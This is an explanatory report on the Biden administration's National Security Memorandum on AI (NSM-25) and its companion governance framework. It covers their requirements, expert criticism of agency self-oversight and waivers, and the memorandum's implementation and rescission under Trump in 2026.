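# The Biden National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25): Reception and Fate

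## What the memorandum and its framework required

President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a directive on the use of artificial intelligence by US defence and intelligence agencies, on 24 October 2024. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

A national security memorandum is a written order from the president to the officials who run defence, intelligence and foreign policy. Such orders became an important source of policy after the Second World War, and their name changes with the president. George W. Bush called his National Security Presidential Directives, and Barack Obama called his Presidential Policy Directives (Congressional Research Service, *Presidential Directives*, 2019). Many stay secret for years or decades, but Biden published NSM-25, except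 for a classified annex that covered adversaries' use of AI, among other matters.

In *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), Randolph Moss of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that a presidential directive, such as NSM-25, has the same legal effect as an executive order and stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a later president acts. The later president can cancel it alone by signing a replacement. Congress can protect a directive by writing its contents into a statute, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it may lack the power to repeal one that rests on the president's own constitutional authority. The closing section of NSM-25 denied everyone a right to enforce it in court.

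Executive Order 14110, Biden's general order on AI of 30 October 2023, called for the memorandum. Section 4.8 gave the National Security Adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to submit a draft (Federal Register, 2023). The draft had to guide agencies in adopting AI and set safeguards for uses that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners. It also had to direct action against hostile uses of AI by other countries. The deadline fell in late July 2024, and Biden signed the final text about three months later. Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025 and ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025), but NSM-25 stayed in force for another sixteen months.

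Ordinary federal agencies already had AI rules by then. In 2024, Shalanda Young, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It required agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers and to follow minimum practices wherever AI could affect people's rights or safety. It excluded AI that is part of a "national security system" and referred to the coming presidential memorandum instead. OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in 2025.

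The U.S. Code defines a national security system mainly by what it does. The term covers any information system run by or for an agency that involves intelligence activities, cryptology for national security, command of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. It also covers systems critical to a military or intelligence mission and systems protected at all times by procedures for classified information. Payroll, finance, logistics and personnel software does not qualify merely because a mission depends on it. This definition determined which rules applied to each federal use of AI. M-24-10 and its successors governed ordinary systems, and NSM-25's companion framework governed national security systems.

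### The orders to agencies

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to have its agencies use powerful AI for national security, with safeguards; and to work with allies on a stable international framework for governing the technology.

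In *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the memorandum mainly concerns frontier models. These are general-purpose systems near the cutting edge, such as those behind ChatGPT. The memorandum contains little about face recognition and the other single-purpose tools that had occupied defence planners for the previous decade. Officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers had directly inspired the memorandum, among them NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a large arms build-up against the Soviet Union.

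Many of the safety orders went to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a body within the Commerce Department. AISI became the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers for safety testing. Because of this role, one senior official described NSM-25 to reporters and analysts as the institute's "formal charter". Within 180 days, AISI was to seek voluntary preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The tests would assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. AISI also had 180 days to publish guidance for developers on testing and managing such risks, and 270 days to send the president the first of its annual reports on its test findings.

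The memorandum assigned tests that needed classified information to other agencies. The National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and the security of classified networks, had 120 days to develop rapid classified testing of how far a model could detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, also had 120 days to seek to develop an equivalent capability for nuclear and radiological risks. It then had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, and to test models both as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications that might make them more dangerous. For chemical and biological threats, the Energy and Homeland Security departments and AISI had 210 days to produce a roadmap for classified evaluations.

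A government agency that wanted to use an AI system for national security remained responsible for judging whether the system was fit for that use, and AISI had no part in that judgment.

The White House worried that the country had strong AI companies but was failing to use their products. Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Adviser, warned that the United States could have the best team and still "lose because we didn't put it on the field". NSM-25 gave the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. The group had 210 days to send written recommendations to the council that oversees federal purchasing rules. It had to look for ways to speed up purchases, open contracts to companies without experienced contracting teams, and let agencies share systems, while keeping checks on safety.

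The White House declared in the memorandum that helping highly skilled foreigners enter and work in the United States lawfully "constitutes a national security priority". The State, Defense and Homeland Security departments were to use every available legal authority to bring in people with expertise in AI and semiconductors. The National Security Adviser had 90 days to convene agencies to discuss speeding up visa processing. The White House Chief of Staff's office was to coordinate efforts to speed up permits for data centres and for the power stations and transmission lines that supply them.

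The intelligence agencies were to protect the companies from espionage. They had 90 days to review whether national intelligence priorities gave enough weight to foreign threats against the American AI industry, and 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The government committee that screens foreign investment was to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or similar secrets. The State Department had 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international AI norms, including responsible military use, through the United Nations, the Group of 7 and direct dealings with allies and competitors.

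The memorandum gave the Chief AI Officers of eleven departments and agencies 45 days to form a coordination group. It also required the main departments and the intelligence community to send the president detailed progress reports, the first after 270 days and then every year for at least five years.

Nearly all of this work was due during the next presidency. Trump took office 88 days after Biden signed the memorandum. The procurement working group, the coordination group and the appointment of Chief AI Officers were due before then. The 90-day tasks were due on 22 January 2025, two days after the inauguration, and the 180-day tasks on 22 April.

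### Prohibited and high-impact uses

A companion document of the same date, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (AI Framework), set limits on agencies' own use of AI. It applied to all AI, not only frontier models. According to CSIS, one reason for keeping it separate was that the Deputies Committee, a White House committee of second-ranking security officials, could then approve changes to it without a new presidential memorandum.

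The AI Framework forbade any use of AI that would break domestic or international law. It then barred agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose" to do any of nine things:

- profile, target or track people "based solely on" their exercise of legally protected rights, such as free expression and assembly;
- "unlawfully suppress or burden" free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- "unlawfully disadvantage" someone because of ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion;
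- detect or infer a person's emotional state from data about them, "except for a lawful and justified reason", such as supporting the health of consenting government staff;
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics "relying solely on biometrics data";
- estimate civilian casualties and collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff responsible for the estimates;
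- make the final decision on a person's immigration status, asylum claim or entry to the country;
- circulate intelligence reports "based solely on AI outputs" without sufficient warning to the reader;
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

The casualty and intelligence-report items let an agency go ahead once it meets the stated condition. The nuclear and immigration items have no such exception, although AI could still inform an immigration decision that a person made.

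Below the prohibitions came "high-impact" uses, which an agency could pursue if it followed the minimum practices. A use was high-impact when the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights, safety or democratic values. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against that definition. They also had to presume that a use met it if the AI controlled or "significantly influences" the outcome of any of seven activities:

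- tracking or identifying people in real time, "based solely on biometrics", for military or police action;
- classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, an insider threat or another national security threat, where the label could affect their safety, liberty, job, immigration status or constitutional rights;
- determining a person's immigration classification or entry to the country;
- the activities in an appendix to M-24-10, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration;
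- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials at risk of becoming weapons unintentionally;
- deploying malicious software in which AI rewrites code without human oversight, in ways that risk unintended behaviour, uncontrolled spread or physical damage to infrastructure;
- producing and circulating finished intelligence analysis by AI alone.

Department heads could add to both lists and had to publish their unclassified additions. Neither list included autonomous weapons. For AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, the AI Framework deferred to Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomy in weapons.

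### The minimum practices, applied to a watchlist

Suppose an intelligence agency wanted a model to sift travel and communications records and recommend people for a terrorist watchlist. If the model selected people solely for their political speech, the first prohibition would rule out the use. Otherwise the use would be presumptively high-impact, because people on the list can lose jobs or be refused entry to the country. From 22 April 2025 the agency would have had to complete the minimum practices before using the model, and the same deadline applied to models already in service.

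The framework required an agency to start with a written risk and impact assessment of the model. Officials had to state the model's purpose, support the expected benefit with figures or qualitative analysis, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. They had to document how the model might fail, for instance by confusing two people with similar names. They had to examine where the data came from and whether the data covered the kinds of cases the model would be used for. If a vendor withheld the training data, the agency needed an adequate description of it. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not to use the model.

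The agency next had to test the model in a realistic setting, and it also could not use a model that failed to perform as intended. It had to look for factors that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, such as markedly lower accuracy for one demographic group. Then, "to the extent practicable", a reviewer not directly involved in developing the system would evaluate it for its intended purpose and give the results to the agency's AI Governance Board, a panel of senior officials. The reviewer could be the agency's own Chief AI Officer.

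The analysts using the model needed training in its limits and expected failures, and the agency needed a process to stop them from deferring to its recommendations too readily. A named chain of people had to remain accountable for each decision. Once the model was in use, the agency had to keep testing it, share the results with the analysts, hold periodic human reviews and deal with new risks. Staff needed a channel for reporting unsafe or prohibited uses. The agency also had to include the model in the annual inventory of high-impact uses it prepared for the National Security Adviser.

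The AI Framework required individual notice only for federal employees, service members and people with a federal job offer. Agencies were to tell them when AI had informed an adverse employment decision about them and, where practicable, have a person reconsider it. The minimum practices did not require agencies to notify the person on the list.

### Waivers

An agency could skip one or more of these practices with a risk-practice waiver. Only the Chief AI Officer could grant one, and the officer could not delegate that power. The officer first had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials, and then assess the risks of the specific system in its specific setting.

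The Chief AI Officer then had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or cause "exceptionally grave damage to national security". In the watchlist case, such a finding would let the officer waive the independent evaluation while the duties to test, train and monitor stayed in place. Officers could use this procedure to waive only the minimum practices, not the nine prohibitions.

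A waiver lasted up to a year. The officer could renew it, or revoke it at any time. After granting or revoking a waiver, the officer had to report its scope, justification and supporting evidence to agency leaders immediately, and to the department head and the National Security Adviser within three days. Each agency had to keep a central record of its waivers, review all of them every year, and reassess any waiver when the conditions of use changed significantly.

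Civil liberties and privacy officers had to describe every waiver in their annual reports, subject to the protection of intelligence sources and methods. Each year, the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and other department heads, as appropriate, were to publish unclassified totals of all waivers and of those still active.

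## How outside experts judged the text

Between 24 October 2024 and 17 January 2025, lawyers, former officials, think tanks and advocacy groups published assessments of NSM-25 and the AI Framework. They could judge only the text, because agencies had just begun to carry it out. Many wrote within a day or two, and some missed part of the package. The law and policy site Just Security collected comments from nine experts. Two of them, Ashley Deeks and Brianna Rosen, described the AI Framework as something officials still had to write, although the White House had released it on the same day as the memorandum.

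### Who would check the agencies

The most common complaint was that agencies would supervise themselves. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote that the policy let them "continue policing themselves" and decide in private how to reduce risks to other people's rights. He noted that neither document mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Amy Miller's *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (2024) reported the same objection from the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology on the day of the release. The Electronic Privacy Information Center agreed a day later in *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024), adding that the rules gave little detail about what agencies' public reports would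 contain.

Faiza Patel, who runs the national security programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told Just Security that almost all the work would happen "behind closed doors". The public did not know which programmes fell under NSM-25 and which under M-24-10, so outsiders could not tell which safeguards applied to a given system. Patel also doubted that internal watchdogs would be effective. She said the Department of Homeland Security's civil rights and privacy offices had consistently failed to stop religious profiling, surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs and intelligence reports on journalists.

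Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, called national security AI a "double black box" because agencies use hard-to-inspect algorithms in operations that the public cannot see. She argued that officials should therefore have to justify their decisions to people not directly involved in the work. None of the reports that NSM-25 required went to Congress. Deeks also wanted the National Security Council to lead a joint review of high-impact operations, like those that reportedly precede targeted killings and offensive cyber operations.

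Rosen, a former National Security Council official, focused on waivers. The memorandum told agencies to balance safeguards against the needs of critical missions. She read this as the executive branch declining to limit its own discretion, which did not surprise her. She objected that intelligence agencies would both run the waiver process and judge how well they had run it, with no mandatory outside board. She welcomed the memorandum's whistleblower protections but did not think they could replace oversight.

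The AI Framework supports the main criticism. Each agency's Chief AI Officer had to advocate the benefits of AI, remove barriers to its use and oversee compliance with the rules. The same officer granted waivers and could serve as the "independent" reviewer of a high-impact system. Deeks had hoped that the AI Governance Boards might force officials to justify their choices to one another, but the Chief AI Officer either chaired the agency's board or chose who did.

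The AI Framework's limits on waivers addressed part of Rosen's criticism. But officers could renew a waiver any number of times, and nobody outside the executive branch had to review it. The published totals would not have shown which systems the waivers covered or which tests the agency had skipped. The framework did not include the joint review that Deeks proposed. The National Security Adviser would learn of each waiver but had no stated duty to act on it.

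Deeks was right about the memorandum, but some information would have reached Congress by another route. Civil liberties and privacy officers had to describe waivers in annual reports that they already wrote under a 2007 law. The U.S. Code requires them to send those reports to congressional committees, including the judiciary and intelligence committees of both houses, and to the oversight board that Toomey found missing. This route was weak, partly because agency employees wrote the reports and could leave out details to protect intelligence sources. The law names ten departments and agencies, and the board can add others, but the list omits the Energy and Commerce departments, both of which NSM-25 covered. Patel had noticed the provision and expected little from it because earlier reports of this kind had often been "sanitized".

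Toomey also objected that people harmed by an AI system would get no notice and no means of redress, both of which the budget office's rules for ordinary agencies provided. The AI Framework reserved both for federal personnel. For everyone else, it listed handling complaints among the tasks that agencies should consider giving to their oversight officials. Federal law already required many of these agencies to have a procedure for privacy and civil liberties complaints. But the objection holds, because a traveller who does not know that a model flagged her has no reason to use that procedure.

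### Why "solely" made the main ban easy to avoid

Toomey and Patel both singled out the ban on using AI to profile, target or track people "based solely on" their exercise of legal rights. The ban would stop an agency from using AI to track protest organisers only because they speak at rallies. It would not apply if an analyst also cited an organiser's recent trip abroad or messages exchanged with someone under investigation. Speech could still account for nearly all of the agency's interest, because the rule sets no standard for how strong the second reason must be. Toomey wrote that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI had a long record of getting round such limits by citing another basis, "however vague or unfounded".

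All nine prohibitions applied only when an agency acted "with the intent or purpose" of doing the forbidden thing, so they did not cover a model that singled out members of one religion as a side effect. Two of them prohibited only what was already unlawful.

An agency that avoided the "solely" ban would usually still have had to assess, test and monitor its system. Those requirements applied to high-impact uses, which were presumed to include models that fed a terrorist watchlist and, according to Patel, social media monitoring in the United States. But the agency itself ran those safeguards and could waive them, so the narrow wording of the ban made the lack of outside oversight matter more. A ban on giving any weight to protected speech would have had a drawback too, because American law protects much speech in praise of violent groups, and analysts would want to consider it alongside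 other evidence. The drafters could have barred targeting based mainly on protected speech, which would have let analysts consider such speech and still covered the protest organisers.

The critics also praised parts of the policy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had worked in Biden's White House and co-written its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which made an exception for national security. He told Just Security that NSM-25 "kind of, maybe" set meaningful limits. He preferred the AI Framework. He was encouraged that it prohibited any uses at all, that these included emotion detection despite an exception for "lawful and justified" reasons, and that its high-impact category closely followed M-24-10. He also liked that officials could update it without a new presidential memorandum, though the same procedure would let a later administration loosen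 it. He thought the two documents went "a lot further" in protecting people than the law strictly required.

Patel praised the administration for addressing a subject that the European Union's AI Act had left out, and welcomed the requirement to check the quality of a system's data. Toomey approved of the ban on AI making final immigration decisions. Justin Hendrix, editor of the news site Tech Policy Press, was less impressed by the memorandum's principles. He counted 22 uses of "human rights" and 45 of "safety" in a document whose purpose, he wrote, was to build AI into every part of the military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

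### What civil-society groups had asked for

Twelve organisations, including the ACLU and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had set out their demands in a July 2024 letter to Sullivan and Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff for policy. The Brennan Center also signed the letter and published it. The signatories wanted M-24-10 to serve as the baseline for national security systems, and they asked that no agency have sole authority to oversee its own compliance.

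| Request in the letter | Provision in NSM-25 or the AI Framework |
|---|---|
| Clear governance structures | A Chief AI Officer and an AI Governance Board in each covered agency |
| Public disclosure of which systems the memorandum covered and how agencies used them | No list of systems; public lists of any prohibited or high-impact categories that an agency added |
| Regular reports to Congress and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | No new reports; waiver details in existing annual reports |
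| Stronger privacy and civil liberties offices | A duty to give oversight officials enough information, training and funding; no new powers |
| Waivers only where strictly necessary, and for a limited time | One-year waivers with no cap on renewals; an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations was enough |
| Testing and assessment in line with M-24-10 | Similar practices, without notice and appeal for the public |
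| Data collection limited to what each programme needs | An order to update data policies within 270 days; no such limit |
| Outside oversight, through a stronger board or a new body | None |

The groups had also listed uses they thought the government should ban or heavily restrict because of the danger. They got a qualified ban on emotion detection and a firm one on final immigration decisions. Social media monitoring became a high-impact use, which partly met the request for heavy restrictions. The AI Framework did not name two other uses on their list, mass surveillance and the selection of targets for military strikes, as prohibited or high-impact, although its general definition of high-impact could have covered both. On the whole, the administration accepted the groups' proposals for procedures inside agencies and rejected most of those that would have let outsiders see or check the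 results.

### Competition and adoption

Other experts worried more about falling behind China. Brandon Pugh, then at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* that competitors would not respect American limits and that the government should avoid restricting its own agencies and industry too much. He was uneasy that a Commerce Department body with no national security mission would coordinate so much of the work. He also wanted officials to keep reviewing the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses so that the lists did not rule out valuable ones.

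Pugh too wrote as if the AI Framework were still to come. Its prohibitions turned out to be few and narrow, and NSM-25 provided for periodic review. The paperwork and testing for high-impact uses were more likely to slow agencies down than the prohibitions were, but Pugh did not estimate by how much. CSIS expected the rules to speed up adoption instead. Sullivan had argued that uncertainty about safety makes agencies cautious, and Allen and Goldston added that civil servants often avoid new tools for fear of breaking a rule they have never heard of. A clear list of banned uses and a known route to approval could remove that fear. This was a prediction about how officials would behave, and it could not be tested by reading the text alone.

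CSIS was less hopeful about hiring and purchasing. It thought the White House had picked the right obstacles, but reviewers had identified the same ones for years and agencies had struggled to remove them. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote that the process for licensing commercial AI services was still too slow and that too few service members had seen what the tools could do. In *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Paul Scharre argued that the national lead was worth little if the best American laboratories led their Chinese rivals by only 18 to 24 months while the Pentagon trailed the private sector by five to ten years.

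Experts disagreed about whether frontier models deserved so much attention. Bill Drexel, also of CNAS, told Just Security that many of the most transformative military uses of AI had little to do with frontier models and that the memorandum did little to support them. Sam Bresnick of CSET noted that it named no military applications for frontier models and omitted the smaller models that run on drones. Caleb Withers, in the CNAS commentary, expected that developers could train models with at least 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4 by 2030, and thought it would be reckless not to prepare for large advances, even in areas where current models had disappointed. Drexel and Bresnick were judging by what had already worked in the field. A strategy meant to last for years had reason to prepare for the advances Withers described, but it could have done so without omitting the smaller models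 used on drones.

Drexel also complained that the United States talked about norms and standards while China offered developing countries training and infrastructure, which could in time give China more influence over those norms. Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law at Liverpool John Moores University, argued that voluntary declarations could not fill the legal gap around military AI and that Washington should lead work on a binding treaty.

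Scharre praised the order to bring in foreign experts and considered barriers to skilled immigration the country's "biggest own-goal" in the AI competition. Constanza Vidal Bustamante, writing in the same CNAS commentary, expected opposition from both parties because the memorandum contained so much more about foreign workers than about training Americans.

Two other think tanks gave mostly favourable assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology praised the plans to protect AI companies from espionage, the list of nine risks that agencies had to manage, and the new governance structure. IST (2024) observed that many start-ups did not understand the threat from foreign spies, and encouraged the FBI to contact the most important companies directly. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Atlantic Council, collected comments from ten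 experts. Its summary praised the risk-management rules and the requirement for unclassified reports, but criticised the broad definition of a national security system, weak guidance on overreliance and misuse, and narrowly drafted prohibitions. Patel and Toomey were among the ten experts, so the last criticism partly repeats their own.

### Voluntary testing of frontier models

AI safety organisations focused on the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In the *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, supported AISI's larger role and called the memorandum "a critical step". But he cautioned against a "purely competitive approach", because a stable international system would require working with rivals as well as allies. He also wanted the government to replace AI companies' voluntary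 commitments with compulsory requirements.

The memorandum was less one-sided than Chaudhry's first point might suggest, since it required the State Department's strategy for international norms to include guidance on engaging competitors. His second point identified a real limit. The White House told AISI to "pursue" tests of two models "subject to private sector cooperation", so a company could refuse. But a presidential memorandum gives orders to agencies, and requiring companies in general to submit their models would probably have needed an act of Congress.

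Think tank specialists raised other problems with the testing plan but also praised parts of it. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight tasks that AISI had to complete or share within a year, including building benchmarks and testing models. He warned that the institute lacked significant funding and staff. He also feared complaints from vendors whose products an agency had dropped, although NSM-25 made the agencies responsible for those decisions. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS thought voluntary tests for privacy risks would work better if Congress first passed a general privacy law. Withers welcomed the instruction to build a permanent testing capability, since Executive Order 14110 had often asked for one-off reports. He also supported classified tests because government data could reveal dangerous abilities that public tests would miss.

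Two other accounts from this field summarised the memorandum without judging it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #43* said AISI "must" test at least two frontier models within 180 days. It omitted that the tests were voluntary, which made the order sound much stronger than it was. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) noted that testing was voluntary. It listed the biological provisions and their deadlines but did not say whether they would reduce the danger.

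### Forecasts before the change of president

Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS noted that every deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on whether the next administration was willing to continue. IST asked the new president to keep the provisions it had praised. CSIS thought that Trump, if he won, might cancel only parts of the memorandum, because some of it matched his positions. In September 2024 he had called for the country to rapidly double its electricity capacity to compete with China on AI.

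Patel ended her assessment by saying that nobody could be certain the documents would remain in force under a new administration. Pugh observed that Republicans had already called for repeals, chiefly because they considered Biden's AI rules burdensome, open to agency overreach and harmful to innovation. He did not predict exactly what they would do in office, but he saw common ground between the parties on the central role of private companies, the need to use AI for national security and the danger of its misuse.

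## What agencies did with its tasks and institutions

NSM-25 was in force for 589 days, 501 of them under Trump. Its last one-off task was due seven weeks before he rescinded it.

| Day | Date | Main work due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | Working group on buying AI |
| 45 | 8 December 2024 | AI National Security Coordination Group |
| 60 | 23 December 2024 | Appointment of Chief AI Officers |
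| 88 | 20 January 2025 | *Trump takes office* |
| 90 | 22 January 2025 | Review of intelligence priorities; talks on visas; a committee on hiring AI experts |
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | Classified cyber testing; nuclear testing; strategy on international norms |
| 150 | 23 March 2025 | Minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems; study of joint development with allies |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | AISI's model tests, guidance and benchmarks; each department's own AI rules |
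| 210 | 22 May 2025 | Plan for classified chemical and biological tests; advice on purchasing rules |
| 240 | 21 June 2025 | Support for biosafety tools, such as screening of DNA orders |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | First progress reports to the president; first annual reports on model tests |
| 365 | 24 October 2025 | Coordination Group's first joint report |
| 540 | 17 April 2026 | Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |
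| 589 | 5 June 2026 | *Trump rescinds NSM-25* |

Outsiders cannot tell how many of these tasks agencies completed, because most of the results, including progress reports and inventories of high-impact systems, were internal. The Biden White House told departments to publish their own AI rules only "to the extent feasible and appropriate". The lack of a public document is therefore weak evidence that an agency ignored a task.

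The AI Framework directed agencies to publish their waiver totals each year. The minimum practices took effect in April 2025, so at least one set of totals should have come due before the rescission. A total of zero would have been ambiguous, because the agency might have followed every practice or might have stopped applying the framework.

### The reviews of early 2025

On his first day in office, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The list included Executive Order 14110, the general AI order that had called for NSM-25, but not NSM-25 itself. Trump instead told his National Security Adviser to review every national security memorandum of the Biden years "for harm to national security, domestic resilience, and American values". The adviser had 45 days, until 6 March 2025, to recommend which to rescind, but Trump did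 not require him to publish the recommendations.

A second review began three days later under Executive Order 14179. FedScoop's *Trump orders review of Biden admin's AI work* reported that the review covered all policies and other actions "taken pursuant to" the revoked AI order. NSM-25 arguably fell under this review too, since the memorandum's opening section described it as fulfilling an instruction in that order. FedScoop asked the White House for its position on NSM-25 and got no answer.

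Trump left NSM-25 in place for almost fifteen months after the March deadline. That could fit a recommendation either to keep it or to rescind it once a replacement was ready. Agencies still legally had to follow it during this time.

It is much harder to establish whether officials acted as if the memorandum bound them. When Trump replaced it, the White House complained that previous administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". If the complaint was about NSM-25 and was accurate, some agencies must have been following its rules. But the White House named no rule or delayed project, so the complaint is poor evidence of what agencies did.

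Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 also left gaps in NSM-25, which took many of its definitions from that order. The memorandum's hiring committee, due on 22 January, was supposed to send a representative to a task force that the order had established. The US Agency for International Development was due to send the president one of the first progress reports on 21 July 2025, but the State Department had taken over its remaining programmes on 1 July.

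Officials could also have weakened the safeguards without changing NSM-25. The memorandum directed them to keep the AI Framework as consistent as feasible with the budget office's rules for ordinary agencies, including any later version of those rules. M-25-21, which the budget office issued in April 2025, gave Trump's officials grounds to revise the framework through the Deputies Committee.

### The AI Safety Institute under three names

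The Commerce Department had set up AISI before NSM-25, and no statute created it. The memorandum gave the institute a presidential mandate to lead unclassified testing of frontier models, but the institute had already signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

In December 2024, AISI and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release. This test is a clearer example of the work NSM-25 called for than their similar November report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had released two days before Biden signed the memorandum. The o1 test would probably have happened anyway under the earlier agreement. In January 2025, before Biden left office, AISI also published a second draft of its guidance for developers on preventing misuse, a subject on which NSM-25 called for guidance by April.

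The Trump administration kept the institute and much of its work. In February 2025 AISI announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI. Later that year the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the title. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, released almost a year before Trump rescinded NSM-25, again gave CAISI a leading role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

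In April 2026 the centre lost a new director within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned after a few months, Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then became acting director. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which supports Colin Shea-Blymyer's 2024 warning about the institute's resources.

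In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models could do, according to the Wall Street Journal, which cited several people familiar with the matter (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports, according to ABC News.

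The centre still published some work. On 24 November 2026 it requested public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covered methods for evaluating "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. The reports that stopped had given results for particular models.

By then the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that the government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts considered more aspirational than accurate.

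The partnership with Scale produced its first benchmark on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Experts wrote the questions to resemble realistic requests whose purpose was unclear, because earlier tests had concentrated on openly harmful ones. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They answered roughly half correctly, and the best got about 67% right. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

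Scale's head of policy said the government had chosen chemistry as the subject. AISI's tasks under NSM-25 had also included work on chemical risks, but the partnership was based on a separate research agreement, which is one reason it could continue after the rescission. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them. This makes the scores a more trustworthy measure of ability but harder for outsiders to check.

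### The June 2026 order on frontier models

On 2 June 2026, three days before he rescinded NSM-25, Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) much of the responsibility for testing cyber capabilities through *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The order required the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified test of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities within 60 days.

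The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model's capabilities pass the threshold for a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which may include operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using its testing provisions to create a licensing requirement.

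NSM-25 had also relied on voluntary cooperation, but it gave the NSA only the classified cyber tests and left the unclassified ones to AISI. The 2026 order does not name CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a right to be consulted, through NIST's director. Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. According to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, the later version added Commerce's right to be consulted and reduced the period of government access from 90 days to 30.

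The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it did not transfer AISI's work on biological and chemical weapons to the NSA. That work lost its specific presidential mandate when Trump rescinded NSM-25 three days later, and NSPM-11 does not mention it. CAISI could still do such work under the Commerce Department's own authority, as the chemistry benchmark showed.

In practice, the centre continued to help test models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The NSA had the more prominent role. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

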